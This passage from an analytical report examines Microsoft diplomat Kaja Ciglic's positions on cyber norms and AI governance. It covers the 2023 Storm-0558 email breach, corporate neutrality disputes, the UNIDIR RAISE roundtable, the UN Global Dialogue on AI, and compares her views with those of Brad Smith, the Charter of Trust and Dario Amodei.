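In 2019, the alliance had no members from Africa, China, Russia or Israel, and Google had not joined. This fell far short of Ciglic's own call to involve every part of the world. Microsoft also had no Transparency Center in Africa at that time. The alliance's membership has since grown by about half, so its makeup may have changed.

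Hurel and Lobato leave open whether governments in the Global South regard Microsoft as an independent voice or as an extension of the United States. One interviewee recalled that some Latin American governments used to distrust the company because it had a monopoly on software and was subject to American law.

### The 2023 email breach

A 2023 intrusion tested the promises to share information and protect all customers. Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators link to China, broke into the Microsoft email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

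The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how the hackers got in. The board was a US government body of officials and private experts that investigated major incidents. Microsoft's system admits a user who presents a digital token signed with a secret key. The hackers had obtained a key from 2016 and used it to sign their own tokens. Microsoft had planned to retire that key in March 2021 but put this off. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw made it valid for business and government email too. When the board reported, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

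The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. On 15 June 2023 the department's security staff noticed unusual access to its mail, and the next day an alert they had designed went off. The alert depended on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service. Customers without the log would have been much less likely to notice the intrusion, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to protect everyone everywhere. The board recommended that cloud companies provide such logs as standard, at no extra charge.

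This also qualifies Ciglic's argument that companies see attacks that governments miss, because the State Department saw this one first. Once alerted, Microsoft identified the other 21 organisations, which the State Department could hardly have done. Each side had information the other needed, which is a better argument for cooperation than the claim that companies know more.

Microsoft's record on sharing information was worse. On 6 September 2023 it published a blog post giving the likely root cause of the intrusion. In November it acknowledged to the board that the post was inaccurate, but it did not correct it until 12 March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so.

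The board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. Other large cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked. The board also said that Microsoft had cooperated fully. The board's findings concern the company's engineering and management and do not mention Ciglic, whose job is diplomacy.

Microsoft did not contest the findings. At a hearing of the House Committee on Homeland Security on 13 June 2024, Smith accepted responsibility for every issue in the report "without equivocation or hesitation", according to The Star's *Microsoft faces heat from US Congress over cybersecurity* (2024). His written testimony, *Microsoft's Work to Strengthen Cybersecurity Protection* (Smith, 2024), described steps to make security part of performance reviews across the company. At the same hearing, he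 asked the government to create "consequences" for state hackers, according to The Record. Microsoft itself faced public criticism and a list of recommendations. A government board with access to the company's staff and documents established the facts, and the Tech Accord has no comparable procedure.

### Neutrality under pressure

Gorwa and Peez use a hypothetical to show the difficulty with a "Digital Switzerland". An American cloud company rents servers to a customer in a country hostile to the United States, and the NSA tries to break into them. The first principle of the Tech Accord would oblige the company to defend that customer against the US government.

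Microsoft has previously fought a US federal warrant in court, over emails stored in Ireland. Hurel and Lobato cite the case as important to how the company sees itself. The dispute ended in 2018, when Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to hand over data they control under a valid warrant, wherever the data is stored. A company can therefore contest an order, but it cannot stay neutral towards the law of its home country.

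The International Criminal Court ran into this problem in 2025. The United States had imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never suspended services to the court as a whole, but acknowledged that Khan had been disconnected. In October the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source product from Germany.

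A second dispute concerned the Israeli military. In August 2025 the Guardian, with the magazines +972 and Local Call, reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. An earlier review for Microsoft had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but the company now ordered another review. On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had found support for parts of the report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He cited the company's ban on using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

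## What does she say about AI rules, and how does she compare with other company voices?

Ciglic has said little about AI in public, and most of it concerns cyberattacks. She spoke about AI most fully in parts of two answers on the Geneva panel of July 2025. In that panel and in the Microsoft interview, she does not discuss how governments should regulate the companies that build AI models, including Microsoft.

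### Are the existing rules enough?

On the panel, Ciglic called the growing use of AI for defence a positive story. According to Digital Watch's transcript, she said security teams were using it to search for software flaws, cope with the number of attacks and get suggestions on how to respond. Attackers had also started using AI, but not consistently or at scale. With a few exceptions, they used it as a "productivity tool" for writing better phishing emails and collecting addresses. She said it was not driving the innovative attacks that people had earlier feared.

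Ciglic said that in the vast majority of cases, states can take existing laws and discuss with companies and others how to apply them, without necessarily making new law. She presumably meant that a few outliers might need a new norm, although the transcript, which is garbled at this point, reads "might not need a new norm". The moderator, Sadhvi Saran of the UN's telecommunications agency, added that a UN working group had found more than 60 international instruments that apply directly to AI. That supports Ciglic's general point, but the count does not show whether the instruments cover the difficult cases.

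Ciglic's account of attackers described what Microsoft had seen up to mid-2025, and she may well have been right about that. In June 2026, however, the US Commerce Department cited a cybersecurity risk when it used export-control law to make the AI developer Anthropic withdraw two advanced models worldwide, as Nolan reported in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* (2026). The withdrawal reflected officials' fears and is not evidence that criminals were already using the models for new kinds of attack. One of them, Fable 5, returned in early July. At a side event of the Global Mechanism's plenary that month, an organiser from the Paris Peace Forum said that AI in cybersecurity had been a niche topic in 2024 and was now a geopolitical one, according to the United Nations transcript.

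Ciglic's preference for existing rules depends only partly on her view of attackers. The cyber norms cover acts and targets, whatever the tool, so a state that intentionally damages another country's power grid breaks the same norm whether a person or a model wrote the code. Her team already held this preference in 2023, when her colleague John Hering argued for carrying out the existing norms and holding violators to account instead of writing new ones, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger together* (2023), a machine-generated summary of an Internet Governance Forum session. Pablo Castro, speaking about Latin America's priorities, took the same position on the 11 norms. There is also a political reason to be cautious about new negotiations, which would give Russia another chance to seek the treaty it wants.

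But the norms apply to states. If AI lets a small criminal group do what once took an intelligence service, more of the damage will come from people the norms do not cover. Governments would then have to rely on the norm of due diligence, which Ciglic says some states already violate. The norms also give no guidance on whether a company should release a model that can break into networks, and her remark that existing laws mostly suffice is of little help there.

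### RAISE, the forum she points to

In the Microsoft interview, Ciglic presents RAISE, the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics, as an example of where diplomatic discussions are heading. She says it turns high-level debate into practical guidance and safeguards that governments and industry can use. UNIDIR runs the roundtable and launched it with Microsoft in Bellagio, Italy, in March 2024. It covers AI in security and defence, including military uses, a wider field than the cyber talks.

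UNIDIR's *RAISE* page lists 26 members, including Ciglic and Michael Karimian, a director in her part of Microsoft. The list also includes officials from the Netherlands, Kenya and Singapore, two researchers from Chinese institutions, one from the Diplomatic Academy of Russia, and Louise Marie Hurel, whose research on Microsoft's influence is among the most careful available. No one listed works for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which develop the strongest public models, but some members have chosen not to appear. Membership does not imply any position on security questions, which probably makes it easier to bring such people together.

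The roundtable's main publication is a policy brief, UNIDIR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2024), written ahead of a summit on military AI in Seoul. It grew out of six themes for cooperation:

- knowledge about the technology
- the human element
- trust-building
- data practices
- managing a system over its whole life
- the risk of destabilisation

RAISE also holds a global conference. At the 2025 meeting in Geneva, UNIDIR's co-deputy head, Gosia Loy, said it was "absolutely indispensable" to involve the tech community from the start in designing and using the frameworks for AI security (UN News, *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'*, 2025). UNIDIR scheduled the next conference for June 2026.

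UNIDIR calls the roundtable neutral and independent, but Microsoft co-founded it and has two employees among the public members. Eight governments and one company, Microsoft, fund the UNIDIR programme that prepared the brief. Nobody has to follow the brief, and the governments' funding makes UNIDIR less dependent on a single donor. Still, Ciglic is recommending a forum that her employer helps fund, and the interview does not mention that funding.

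Karimian has said more than Ciglic about what companies should do. He worked on Microsoft's human rights team before joining its digital diplomacy team, according to Singapore International Cyber Week's *Speaker* page. In June 2025 he spoke at a RAISE session recorded in Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025). He argued that companies are often the first to discover the risks of AI because they build and deploy it. He said they should therefore document what a system can and cannot do, keep monitoring it and make audits possible. He also said they should check for harm from the design stage until the system goes out of use, and share expertise with countries that are still developing their rules.

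Another panellist, Alexi Drew of the International Committee of the Red Cross, explained why checks at the end are not enough. If developers train a model on data from rich countries and an aid agency uses it in a poor one, the model may favour some groups over others because its data do not fit the place. If the developers also tested it elsewhere, they probably missed the fault, and no review after deployment can fully repair it.

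Karimian named no auditor or penalty in the opening remarks. Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences doubted that companies would open up their algorithms, because they protect their core technology. An Egyptian Supreme Court judge asked who is responsible when companies in rich countries control the technology and people in poorer countries suffer the harm. The panel's general answer was that everyone shares responsibility, which leaves people who are harmed with no one in particular to hold accountable. Jingjie He also said that RAISE had funding problems and that more of its participants should contribute resources. If they do not, Microsoft's support will matter more.

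### Access to the UN's AI Dialogue

Companies found it much easier to join the UN's new talks on AI than its cyber talks. The General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025, and it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 3,000 people came, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 stakeholder entities (companies, civil society groups and universities). Egriselda López, one of its two co-chairs, also chairs the UN's cyber talks, the Global Mechanism, where one state's objection can keep an applicant out.

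Companies and other groups still had to register for the Dialogue and go through accreditation, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, but they had a larger part in it than in the cyber talks. A government and a stakeholder co-chaired each of the four thematic discussions. Costa Rica's representative chaired the one on safe and trustworthy AI with Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation. On its first panel, an adviser to the Japanese government and Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian IT company, each had three minutes to answer the same question.

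Ahmed's answer shows well what a company can add. According to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* transcript, Infosys had tried to use an AI model to match the rules of different countries and standards bodies. The model produced a plausible overview but got the details wrong. In the international standard Ahmed described, "transparency" means a model must be explainable, while under the EU's AI Act it means keeping logs and other evidence. He asked participants to build a shared map of the individual requirements. Such a map would also save Infosys money, and he was open about the cost of complying with so many different rules.

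American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. The Costa Rican co-chair said that the countries and companies with the most computing power also have more influence over which risks people measure and which tests they accept. Giving every company a seat does not remove this advantage, and may add to it.

The UN can be so open partly because states do not negotiate at the Dialogue. It ends with a summary by the co-chairs, a format the UN says it chose so that every country can take part on an equal footing. A government loses very little by letting a company say something it dislikes. None of the seven themes set by the General Assembly deals specifically with military use, which removes another reason for states to keep outsiders away. In the cyber talks, by contrast, access was disputed throughout the last working group. ICT4Peace's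 *The Weaponisation of Cyberspace and a New “Global Mechanism” at the UN* calls the result "far from ideal" for transparency, though better than before. For Ciglic, the cybercrime convention is a stronger precedent than the Dialogue, because states let companies in while they were negotiating a binding text.

### Other company voices

Hering works on the same issues as Ciglic and shares most of her views. In 2023 he acknowledged that it is legitimate to question why private companies take part in governance discussions, and answered that they should have a voice but governments should decide. He also called the UN's way of including outsiders ad hoc. In June 2026 Hurel interviewed him for a video by the British defence think tank RUSI. RUSI's *Who Rules Cyberspace?* introduces the interview with the question of whether a company like Microsoft supports statecraft, performs it, or does something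 that has no name yet.

Brad Smith speaks about AI as a product. In an interview in July 2026, he told Nolan that the United States had "regulation without transparent or complete rules". He thought the government was right to act on a security concern about Anthropic's model, and that frontier models, the most advanced ones, need assessment before release. But the only legal tool the government had found was export control, and Smith wanted it to have better ones without being heavy-handed. He also had a commercial reason, because foreign customers will not buy American services unless they are confident that the supply will continue.

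Ciglic thinks existing norms are mostly enough to govern what governments may do to each other online, while Smith wants new legislation on when a government may stop a company from selling a model. These positions are compatible because they concern different issues.

The Charter of Trust shows that companies can also want binding rules for their own industry. Siemens and eight industry partners signed it at the Munich Security Conference in February 2018, two months before the Tech Accord, and it now has 16 members, according to Siemens' *Charter of Trust* page. The charter calls for binding rules and standards. Its ten principles, as summarised by Digital Watch, include security by default, baseline requirements throughout the supply chain, cybersecurity provisions in free trade agreements and mandatory certification by independent third parties for critical infrastructure and critical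 connected devices.

Companies seem to ask for rules where their own business needs them. Siemens sells industrial equipment to customers who have to trust it, while foreign intelligence services attack Microsoft's software and cloud. Google's proposal from the same period would have let police in countries with adequate privacy and human rights standards ask internet companies for evidence directly, because the usual route through governments could take ten months or more.

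In a statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that democracies should lead in AI so that authoritarian countries could not use it to gain military dominance. He also said that international talks should pay more attention to security risks. AI companies had committed to safety plans, and Amodei argued that governments should enforce the transparency of these plans and support testing by outside evaluators.

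| | Who should decide | What they ask of states | What the company accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciglic | States, after hearing others | Apply existing law and norms; stop tolerating cybercriminals | The Tech Accord; neutrality between customers |
| Hering | Governments | Carry out existing norms; give outsiders regular access | The same commitments, as a Microsoft colleague |
| Smith, on AI | Governments, under clear rules | Suitable legal tools for frontier models | Assessment of frontier models before release |
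| Charter of Trust | Governments and companies share responsibility | Binding standards; cybersecurity in trade agreements | Security by default; independent certification |
| Amodei | Governments, with democracies in the lead | Enforce transparency of safety plans; support outside testing | A safety policy that Anthropic writes itself |

Ciglic and the other company voices differ least on who should decide, since none of them claims a vote for companies. Most of their other differences follow from their jobs. Ciglic deals with foreign ministries, so it would be unfair to read her silence on model testing as opposition. Microsoft sets out its AI commitments elsewhere, for example in the transparency report that its *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) introduces.

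Ciglic and Amodei differ on two substantive points. Ciglic pledges a "neutral Digital Switzerland" that protects customers everywhere, whereas Amodei openly wants one group of countries to stay ahead of another. Ciglic's team also takes sides when it argues against authoritarian visions of cyberspace, but it does not ask for one side to have better technology. The second difference is that Amodei asks governments to make sure companies keep their safety promises, which Ciglic does not do in her statements about the Tech Accord.
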